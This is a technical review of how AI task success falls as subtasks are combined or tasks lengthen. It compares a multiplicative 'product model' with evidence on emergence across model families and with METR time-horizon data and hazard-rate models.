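Instructions about the same text can interfere because they constrain the same words. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting unrelated questions in one prompt. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own three times out of three, then combined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them. Because the model may have answered some of these correctly by luck, they measured its accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs, so that they wouldn't mistake the end of that luck for a loss from combining questions.

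Claude Opus 5 still lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy per question when it answered ten graduate-level science questions together. If its per-question accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 93% and failures were independent, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

As the number of questions k grew, the number of reasoning tokens per question fell roughly as a power of k, with a median exponent of -0.54, so a question among ten got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone. Every question lost about the same fraction of its reasoning. Questions that needed long reasoning lost the most accuracy, while short factual questions showed no substantial loss. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context, so the prompts weren't simply too long.

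A forecaster should therefore measure subskills with the same amount of reasoning that the system will use for them in the composite task. Each model tended to fail the same questions across group sizes (a correlation of 0.81), so testing questions in small groups helps predict which ones will fail in larger groups. Results from another model help much less, because the correlation between models was only 0.24.

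### The same steps inside a longer task

In many tasks each step depends on the last, so adding steps changes more than the number of questions. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether the early steps stay equally easy when more steps follow. In a chain of arithmetic steps, the model multiplied a starting digit by the first number in one list, added the first number in another, then repeated this with the result and the next number in each list. The first half of each long chain was identical to a short chain, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the added length.

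Zhao ran four preregistered experiments, each with 100 new chains and eight attempts at every length. Three used the model Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b with chains twice as long. Accuracy here means getting every shared step right.

| Experiment | Chain lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
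| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Decomposition | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts when the task ended there and in 72% when 24 more steps followed. The product model predicts 76% success on all 48 steps (0.87^2), but Zhao's published estimates imply an actual rate of at most about 22%, which corresponds to a slope above 3 between the two lengths.

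The extra difficulty came mainly from the longer lists. In the decomposition experiment, lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 from the same lists lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. An added instruction to stop early seemed to help slightly, so these figures add up to more than the total drop. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more values also clearly lowered accuracy.

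The decline in reasoning that Li and colleagues found doesn't explain this result, because Qwen3-8B generated more tokens per step when the chain doubled in length. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate sums, the model behaved more as Li and colleagues would predict. It generated fewer tokens per sum, and its accuracy on the first 24 sums fell by 3.6 points.

When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. Splitting a long task into separate calls can therefore make the product model more accurate, as long as something checks the value passed between them.

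These tests used artificial sums on two fairly small models. They show that we can't assume equal difficulty, which also limits what we can infer from time-horizon curves about how agents fail.

### A geometric curve with the wrong projections

Mittal found more support for the product model. The study tested nine models on four kinds of multi-step task, with 2 to 32 steps, and compared how well three shapes fitted the decline in success: a geometric curve (p^k), a sudden threshold, and a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

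Outperforming two alternatives is weak evidence that the slope is 1. On the hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight steps, so the product model predicts 76% with sixteen, but the actual rate was 13%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with sixteen steps (33%) than with four (7%), although a product of probabilities can't increase as steps are added. The rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 15, so small samples probably explain some of this irregularity, but not the fall from 87% to 13%.

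Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the risk of error rises as a run continues. But accuracy would fall even if the risk of a new error were constant, because once a running balance is wrong, the later balances are usually wrong too. To show that later steps are riskier, a researcher has to count errors only among runs that have been correct so far, as Zhao did. The same caution applies to the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. A model that makes more errors after its first one loses partial credit, but a run that needed every step right had already failed at the first error.

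The study's projections do not match its own formula. From a mean reliability of 61% per step, Mittal projects 42% success on tasks with 8 steps and 24% on tasks with 100. But 0.61^8 is 1.9%, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. No other single rate works either, because 42% at 8 steps requires 90% reliability per step and 24% at 100 steps requires 98.6%. The projections may be averages over models and tasks, some with reliability near 100%. They are not reliable forecasts for any one system.

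### When multiplication is a fair approximation

Averaging success rates across tasks before applying the product model can underestimate composite success, even when every individual task obeys the model. Suppose half the items in a test have a success rate of 100% per step and the other half 60%. The average is 80%, which predicts a five-step success rate of 33% (0.8^5). But the system completes five steps on all of the easy items and 8% of the hard ones (0.6^5), for an average of 54%. The product model requires failures to be independent for a given item, and a forecaster has to raise each item's own success rate to the power k before averaging. Estimating those rates takes repeated attempts at the same item.

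Multiplication also assumes that the system doesn't recover from errors. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time but can detect a failure and try once more, its success rate per step becomes 96%, and ten steps succeed 66% of the time instead of 11%. The multiplied estimate already accounts for this if the single-step test allows the same second attempt, because p then includes it. The estimate is too low if testers score only the first attempt but the finished system can check its work and retry.

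There must also be only one route to success. A system that can try two independent ten-step routes, with an 80% success rate per step, succeeds 20% of the time, nearly twice the rate for one route. Some successes skip the intended steps. Wang's robot sometimes completed a simpler task, moving an object to the sink, by accidentally dropping it in.

The remaining condition, that subskills are no harder inside a longer task, failed most clearly in these experiments, which affects the shape of the composite curve as well as its height. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason before answering, followed a single instruction about equally often (96% and 95%), but R1 followed ten instructions together twice as often as V3 (38% compared with 19%). V3 followed all ten about as often as it would have followed 41 independent instructions, and R1 about as often as 19. If subskills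 also interfere less with each other as training compute grows, composite success can rise while isolated subskills barely improve, and more steeply than multiplying their success curves would predict.

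## Checking the predicted rise against families of models

Studies of emergence usually hold the task fixed and change the model. They test one task on a family of models that share a design and differ in size, so k stays the same while the subskills improve. If the subskills are equally hard, fail independently and get no harder inside a longer task, the product model makes three predictions about such a family:

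1. Tasks with a larger k reach 10% success later. The delay in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, a tenfold increase in scale for each doubling of k, matches a power-law-error curve with an exponent of 0.30.
2. On the log-minus-log plot, the curve for k subskills runs parallel to the curve for one, ln k above it. Put another way, -ln P for a ten-part task is twice that for a five-part task at every model size.
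3. The rise starts quickly and finishes slowly. Success reaches 50% about 40% of the way from 10% to 90%, measured in log-compute.

The second prediction is the hardest to meet because the ratio has to hold at every size. The third provides little information about k, since a single subskill with power-law error rises in the same lopsided way as ten logistic subskills combined. A steeper rise is not on the list because it depends on the shape of the subskill curve.

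### Longer answers from GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two worked examples, then multiplied two-digit numbers or added four-digit numbers. The researchers compared results for targets one to five digits long. When they required an exact match, success on four- and five-digit targets seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model.

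They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer. On this score, the models improved gradually at every length.

Their formula accounts for both results. If p is the chance of getting one token right, an exact match on L tokens has probability p^L, while the average edit distance is about L × (1-p). The table applies this formula to an invented family of models with GPT-3's sizes. The family's loss per digit, -ln p, falls as the inverse square root of model size, and a model with a billion parameters would get each digit right half the time.

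| | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit right | 31% | 54% | 77% | 95% |
| All five digits right | 0.3% | 5% | 26% | 77% |
| Average wrong digits out of five | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The two curves are equally steep on a logarithmic axis, although the five-digit row looks much more sudden than the one-digit row. With the power-law loss that Schaeffer and colleagues used for illustration, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach any given success rate on five-digit answers as on one-digit answers. Both curves climb from 10% to 90% over a 480-fold increase in model size. They are also equally steep when plotted against log-compute, because compute usually grows as a power of model size, which only rescales a logarithmic axis.

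The two curves look different because the model sizes are unevenly spaced. Five-digit success climbs from 26% to 77% between the last two models, which differ 26-fold in size. Single-digit success makes the same climb between 0.27 and 7 billion parameters, a range that contains the other three models. The curves would look much more alike if the sizes were evenly spaced.

The formula also predicts that small models succeed occasionally. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% would score zero on about three out of four 100-question tests. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target grew longer, as expected if the success rates of the individual steps multiply.

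These results support the first prediction and are consistent with the second, but they don't test the second precisely. The derivation assumes a constant error rate per token, which Schaeffer and colleagues call empirically false. Four models are also too few to determine the shape of a curve.

The formula applies to only part of the evidence for emergence. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the BIG-bench abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Exact match depends on the product of token probabilities, but multiple-choice grade doesn't, since the model gets the point whenever it gives the right option the highest probability. A sharp multiple-choice curve therefore needs another cause, such as several subskills inside the model's reasoning or a sudden change in one of them. Quanta Magazine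 reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the notion of emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sharp curves deliberately. They trained small image classifiers of different sizes to read handwritten digits, then gave credit only if a classifier labelled every image in a group of K correctly. The experiment varies both K and model size, but it can't test whether success rates multiply, because the result is guaranteed. If the groups are random and the classifier reads each image separately, the average success rate on a group has to be p^K, where p is the classifier's accuracy on single images.

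### Measuring success that ordinary tests miss

Hu and colleagues came closer to testing the shape of the curve. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with ordinary text. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grew roughly as the square of model size. With PassUntil, their repeated-sampling method, they allowed up to 10,000 attempts per programming problem and up to 100,000 on other tasks.

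A power-law-error curve is a straight line on the log-minus-log plot. The measured points lay close to such lines on three tasks: HumanEval, Date Understanding (questions about calendar dates) and Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis). Hu and colleagues fitted the lines to results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict how often the 2.4-billion-parameter model would succeed.

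| Task and training data | Measured | Predicted from one line | Predicted from a line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

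The 0.05% error in the abstract is the best of four results. Fitting each question separately reduced the error on three of the tests but doubled it on Emoji Movie. Even so, predicting a success rate of a third of one percent to within 2% is impressive, because a conventional test with 47 questions would probably have given a score of zero.

The forecasts cover a short distance near the bottom of the curve. The largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next largest and never averaged above 6% success. The results therefore do not test the slow finish, or the range near 100% where different subskill shapes give different predictions for large k.

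Two of the HumanEval problems allow a rough check of the second prediction, because Hu and colleagues published success rates for each model size:

| | 0.5 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| Harder problem | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |
| Ratio of -ln P | 7 | 11 | 21 |

The ratio triples, whereas it would stay constant if the harder problem differed only in needing more subskills of the same kind. The 0.06% figure apparently comes from one pass in 1,600 attempts, but chance would only move the first ratio between about 6 and 11. Hu and colleagues chose these two problems to show how much difficulty varies, so the pair may be extreme. Still, the harder problem seems to need subskills that improve more slowly, and no value of k can represent that.

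### The tasks that curved the other way

Hu and colleagues found accelerated emergence, the downward bend on the log-minus-log plot, on five of a set of eight BIG-bench tasks. Each task gives a model four examples of an unusual pattern. One asks it to rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and another asks it to repeat a list of letters. On the other three of the eight, one or two of the smallest models never passed. The curve for one of those three, spelling a word backwards, bent slightly upwards.

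Hu and colleagues concluded from the downward bends that multi-step reasoning was not the cause. That follows only if each step, plotted on its own, gives a straight line, and they did not measure the steps separately.

If the steps are logistic instead, how strongly the curve bends depends on k. With k equal subskills that each succeed with probability F = P^(1/k), the plotted curve falls at a rate of (1-F)/(-ln F) per unit of x. The next table gives this rate at the two ends of a range that repeated sampling can cover.

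| k | Rate of drop at 0.001% success | Rate at 10% success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.1 times |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.05 times |

The curve bends strongly over this range with one logistic subskill but is almost straight with a hundred. Adding subskills moves the measured range to a straighter part of the same curve, because with a hundred, each subskill is already 89% reliable when the whole task succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

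Hu and colleagues are therefore right that multiplying subskill success rates does not produce the acceleration, but their data cannot show that the tasks have only one step. A strong bend is consistent with one or a few subskills that accelerate on their own, and it is evidence against many equal logistic subskills.

A researcher could help settle the matter by using PassUntil on only the first item of a list and checking whether its curve already bends. Failures on different items probably aren't independent, because a model that has identified the pattern is likely to get every item right. A five-letter list may therefore have an effective k close to 1.

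Hu and colleagues proposed a different cause. A model may contain several circuits (groups of internal connections that do a particular job) that can each solve the task, so it needs only the best one to succeed, whereas a composite task requires every subskill to succeed. If each circuit follows its own straight line on the plot, the model follows the lowest line at each size, and its curve bends downwards wherever a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one.

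A formula with two circuits matched the measurements better than a straight line, but this is weak support because the formula has four adjustable parameters instead of two and each series had only seven models. Hu and colleagues call their validation superficial. If their two-circuit account is right, a curve fitted to small models can fail without warning when a better circuit takes over.

### Other causes of a sharp curve

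*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reports of emergence but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. Several groups have proposed causes that don't involve multiplying the success rates of subskills.

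One proposal is that some abilities appear only once the pre-training loss, a model's average error at predicting its training text, falls below a threshold. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, performance improved from the start. The other four were multiple-choice exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size.

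The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the right option. It also remained under the Brier score, a squared-error measure under which emergence had disappeared in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, which a model can do without learning any answers.

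The common threshold is hard to explain with the product model. A word problem takes several steps and an exam question needs only a one-letter answer, so the word problems should have started to improve at a lower loss. However, the exam questions may also need several subskills, and the 25% floor from guessing hides weak ones. A model that knew the answers to 1% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 25.75% on average. Flat scores therefore don't prove that the skill was absent.

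A second proposal is that sharp curves come from luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. They trained 200 copies of each model size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded.

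As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Someone who trained one model of each size could therefore have seen either a smooth rise or a sudden one.

Multiplication could produce a similar split by turning a moderate spread in digit accuracy into a wide spread in scores. A copy that gets each digit right 99% of the time would complete 67% of 40-digit sums, while one at 95% would complete 13%. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues looked at the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which involves no product, and found that the copies still formed two groups.

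They found the same split in 80 copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting each copy's last layers and retraining it on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in multiple-choice format, and the rest scored at least 25%. All copies of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at about the guessing level or above. Much of the sudden gain in this experiment came from a single subskill, answering in the required format.

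The third proposal concerns attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a language model uses. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to predict a single token to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

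The jump coincided with new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the gain by copying these patterns from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. The sequence task needed at least two patterns, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies a token, so even a task with a one-token answer can be composite internally.

They also trained models on grids whose cells change by fixed rules. Making the grid larger lengthened the period without progress, but applying the rule more times at each step did not. If each application is a subskill, a larger k brought no delay in this case.

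The next table lists measurements that would distinguish these causes from multiplication, along with the circuits that Hu and colleagues proposed.

| Rival cause | What to measure | If multiplication is the cause | If the rival is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | where word problems of different length start to improve | longer problems start at a lower loss | all lengths start at the same loss |
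| Luck in training | success on a single step, in many copies of one size | one group of copies | two groups |
| New attention patterns | success on a single step during training | a gradual rise | a jump |
| Several circuits | whole-task curve when each step is a straight line on the plot | straight, or bending upwards | bending downwards |

Luck and multiplication can also act together, as when each of k subskills appears suddenly at a random and independent point in training. A single run then succeeds abruptly when its last subskill appears, however large k is. Across many runs, the share that has all k subskills at a given point is the product of the shares that have each one. We can therefore infer almost nothing about k from the steepness of a single run's curve, but the average over many runs could follow the product model closely.

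### Varying length and size together

Testing the predicted rise directly requires models of several sizes and tasks of several lengths. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. He counted a task as learned once accuracy was at least 50% in three consecutive measurements.

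At the middle level, larger models generally learned the hard tasks in fewer training steps. Addition took 5,700 steps in the smallest model and 2,600 in the largest, while multiplication took 6,900 and 3,400. Copying five tokens, one of the easy tasks, took 400 to 700 steps at every size.

Longer problems took longer to learn, as the product model predicts, but the delay was much larger than it predicts. The 7.4-million-parameter model learned to multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit number in 4,700 steps, but needed 56,000 for two two-digit numbers, even though the answer is only about one digit longer. Going from three equal logistic subskills to four would delay the 50% point by 0.32 units. For this to explain the twelvefold delay, one unit would have to equal more than a thousandfold increase in training. The extra time must therefore come mainly from the digits being harder to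 learn rather than from the additional digit.

Billa also measured the probability that the models gave to correct answers. This probability crossed its own midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%, when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. Multiplying the success rates for each digit would produce such a lag, since four digits at 50% each give 6% for the whole answer. Other causes that make partial progress appear before complete answers would produce it too.

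Comparisons across model families are less informative because size predicts subskill success poorly. In Mittal's agent study, reliability per step had a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of model size among open models. Size thus accounts for about 13% of the variation in reliability, and raising reliability to the power k magnifies the remaining variation. A forecaster who combines several families should plot composite success against measured subskill success, or draw a separate curve for each family.

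The most useful recent data come from *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), whose models read questions and write answers entirely as images. On text tasks, the error per step fell from 17.4% at 7.6 million parameters to 3.7% at 458 million. A power law fitted to models of up to 130 million parameters predicted the largest model's error to within 2%.

Success on word problems, where the model wrote out its intermediate steps, rose from 3.7% at 7.6 million parameters to 78.6% at 130 million. In the product model with a fixed k, -ln P for the whole problem and -ln p for a step must fall by the same factor. The power law gives a step error of about 6% at 130 million parameters, so -ln p fell threefold, but -ln P fell 14-fold. A problem would have to contain 17 average steps to match the smaller model's success rate, but only four to match the larger model's.

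The step error is an average over several text tasks, so the steps in word problems may have improved faster than the average. The larger models may also have become better at carrying results from one step to the next, which a per-step average would not capture. Chu and colleagues found that success on the same word problems stayed near 1% when the models had to answer without writing out the steps.

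## Testing the prediction on tasks of different length

Most experiments on families of models use tasks of a few digits or steps. METR's time-horizon data cover a much wider range of lengths, from one second to 30 hours of human work. If every minute of human work adds about the same number of equally hard subskills, a task's length is proportional to k, and METR's data show how success changes with both k and the quality of the AI system.

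### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest, at about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Each AI system tried each task about eight times.

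For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length:

P = 1/(1+(T/h)^β)

Here T is the task's length, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on this curve is h/4^(1/β), or a quarter of h when β is 1.

The 50% horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By November 2026, according to the report that Faisal relays, it had reached about a work week. The growth has sped up:

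| Period and tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original 170 tasks | 207 days |
| 2023 to January 2026, expanded 228 tasks | 131 days |
| 2024 to January 2026, expanded 228 tasks | 89 days |
| Latest report, November 2026, with longer tasks | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

The second and third rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). When METR used its older measurements to take the expanded series back to 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, so the choice of period affects the doubling time more than the change of tasks does.

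Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

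### A constant chance of failure per minute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed the simplest link between task length and k. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that a system has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is always the same if it has not failed yet. If it gets through each minute with probability q, it completes a T-minute task with probability q^T. Setting this to 1/2 at T = h gives q = 2^(-1/h), and therefore:

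P = 2^(-T/h)

This is the product model with one subskill per minute, and h works like a half-life. A system with a one-hour horizon completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a 15-minute task 84% of the time. The model also avoids the problem of choosing a unit for k, because only the total time enters the formula, not the number of parts the work is divided into.

To forecast success, suppose the horizon h doubles at a steady rate. Success on a task of length T is 10% when T/h = log2(10) = 3.32, and 90% when T/h = log2(1/0.9) = 0.152. For success to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 3.32/0.152 = 21.9, which takes 4.45 doublings. This factor doesn't depend on T, so the rise takes equally long for every task.

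| Task length | Horizon when success is 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 6 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 1 hour | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 6.6 hours |
| 10 hours | 3 hours | 10 hours | 66 hours |

At 207 days per doubling, the success rate in each row takes 2.5 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and the rise starts 1.9 years later than in the row above. Success on longer tasks therefore comes later but does not rise more steeply.

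The power-law-error curve behaves the same way for the same reason. The negative log of success on a one-minute subskill is (ln 2)/h, which falls exponentially over time. Training compute has also grown exponentially, so this quantity falls as a power law in compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and caused all the progress, the exponent would be about 0.76.

### Do longer tasks rise more steeply?

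Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons tests whether success rises more steeply over time on longer tasks. A task of a given length reaches 50% success when the 50% horizon passes that length, and 80% success when the 80% horizon does. If success rose more steeply on longer tasks, the gap between these two dates would shrink as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would double faster than the 50% horizon.

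Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. Task length doubles 11.7 times between 2 seconds and 110 minutes, so at three days per doubling, the wait between 50% and 80% success shortens by 35 days over that range, out of an average of about 480. The three-day difference is well within the margin of error. If the 80% horizon had doubled 10% faster, the wait would have shrunk by about half over the same range.

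The slopes provide a second test. If β is the same for every system, success depends only on the ratio T/h, and progress moves the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and compared how well many ways of fitting the data predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Small real differences between the slopes could still be lost in the noise, because separate slopes are hard to estimate from so few tasks.

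These tests provide limited evidence about the shape of the subskill curve. If the subskills were logistic and each took a minute, going from a 10-minute task to an 8-hour one would narrow the climb by only about 3%, because the steepening is almost complete by k = 10. That change is too small to detect in METR's data. Subskills that follow the normal curve would narrow the climb by more than a third, so steady slopes are some evidence against normal subskill curves.

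Success rates on longer tasks have risen faster in calendar time. In Ord's model, this is because the hazard now falls faster for tasks of every length. At 207 days per doubling, 4.45 doublings take 2.5 years, but at the latest rate they take 1.3 years. Someone who compared a one-minute task in the early 2020s with a day-long task in 2026 would see a steeper curve for the longer task and might attribute the difference to its larger k instead.

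### The gap between the two horizons

The constant-hazard model underestimates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. It puts the 80% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or about 3 times shorter, but Kwa and colleagues measured it as 4 to 6 times shorter. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than the model predicts, and rises more gradually with time. A ratio of 5 corresponds to a logistic slope of 0.86, at which the climb from 10% to 90% success takes 7.4 doublings of the horizon instead of the model's 4.45. At 207 days per doubling, that is 4.2 years instead of 2.5.

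Errors in the human times could explain part of the discrepancy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. Such errors put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the curve. A rough correction lowered the 50% horizons of leading systems by about 30% and raised their 80% horizons by about 20%. This would reduce a ratio of 5 between the two horizons to 2.9, close to Ord's prediction. But Barry couldn't rule out that neither horizon needs correcting, so the correction is too uncertain to reconcile the model with the data.

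The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is fragile for recent systems. METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. When Barry changed the data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours even though the results had improved. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower. The original ratio is therefore weak evidence that success on long tasks now rises more slowly.

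### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Under the constant-hazard model, a 30-minute task has 15 times as many subskills as a 2-minute one and should become solvable 3.9 doublings later, or 2.2 years at 207 days per doubling. On METR's tasks, the two lengths become solvable at nearly the same time.

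They also plotted each system's predicted success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. Testing the delay requires a similar graph, with one success curve for each k. The curves for 4 minutes and 15 minutes almost coincide, while the others are well separated. The flexible curve predicted held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be an artifact of one fit.

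The flat stretch affects the delay more than it affects the steepness. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds of success equal the system's ability minus a multiple of the task's difficulty. A harder task therefore has the same success curve, shifted toward higher ability, even where difficulty doesn't follow task length. The abilities they estimated with the other model nearly match METR's horizons once rescaled, so the pace of progress on METR's chart stays about the same.

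The tasks under a minute also make small k hard to test, because Kwa and colleagues took them from a suite of single-step questions and the longer tasks from elsewhere, and success jumps at the boundary. Models can also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, such as the one about the shell script. METR's data are therefore weakest in the range where a test would be most informative, since extra subskills should steepen the curve most there.

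### When the hardest subtask decides

A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to contain an exceptionally hard one. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* presents a model in which only the hardest subtask matters. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating like those used for chess players. The ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other.

In the model, a task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask. The AI system draws n_M numbers from the same distribution, and it succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest. All n_M + n_T numbers come from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest of all. The chance that the highest belongs to the system is therefore:

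P = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to the task's length, this becomes 1/(1+T/h), which is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio at the edge of the measured range. Success rises from 10% to 90% over log2(81) = 6.3 doublings of h, whatever the task's length. Like Ord's model, Hilton's predicts that success on longer tasks comes later but doesn't rise more steeply.

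Hilton used METR's code to check the slope, which averaged 0.86 across 14 AI systems and ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5. The human slope was 0.56. Hilton attributes slopes below 1 to noise in the human times. Until March 2026, METR's code also contained a penalty that made every slope slightly too shallow, which probably affected Hilton's figures. Correcting for the noise and the penalty moves the average towards 1, but the noise argument would support Ord's model just as much.

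The two models differ most on tasks much longer than a system's horizon. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, Ord's model predicts success once in a thousand attempts and Hilton's once in eleven. Hilton notes that Ord's model, which assumes a constant hazard, leaves out a system's ability to recover from small errors, while Hilton's, which is based on the hardest subtask, leaves out failures on easier ones.

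In a reply to Hilton, Ord suggested that a more natural model would have the system attempt subtasks of varying difficulty in sequence and would multiply its chances of success on each. This is the product model with unequal subskills. Ord's own result is one extreme of that model, and a single decisive subtask is the other. He described the constant hazard as a null hypothesis that he expected a better model to outperform.

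### A hazard that seems to fall

The first sign that the hazard might not be constant came from human results. Kwa and colleagues found that people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but Ord pointed out that it was still above 20%. People might correct their earlier mistakes better than AI systems do. These results also combined people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

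In 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on:

P = 2^(-(T/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if the shape κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every AI system had a κ below 1, and people had a κ of about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the constant hazard. He noted that the systems' values clustered around 0.6 and changed little as systems improved over the years. Almost all the progress came from the scale of the curve, not its shape, so the prediction that success rises no more steeply on longer tasks still holds without the constant-hazard model that first produced it.

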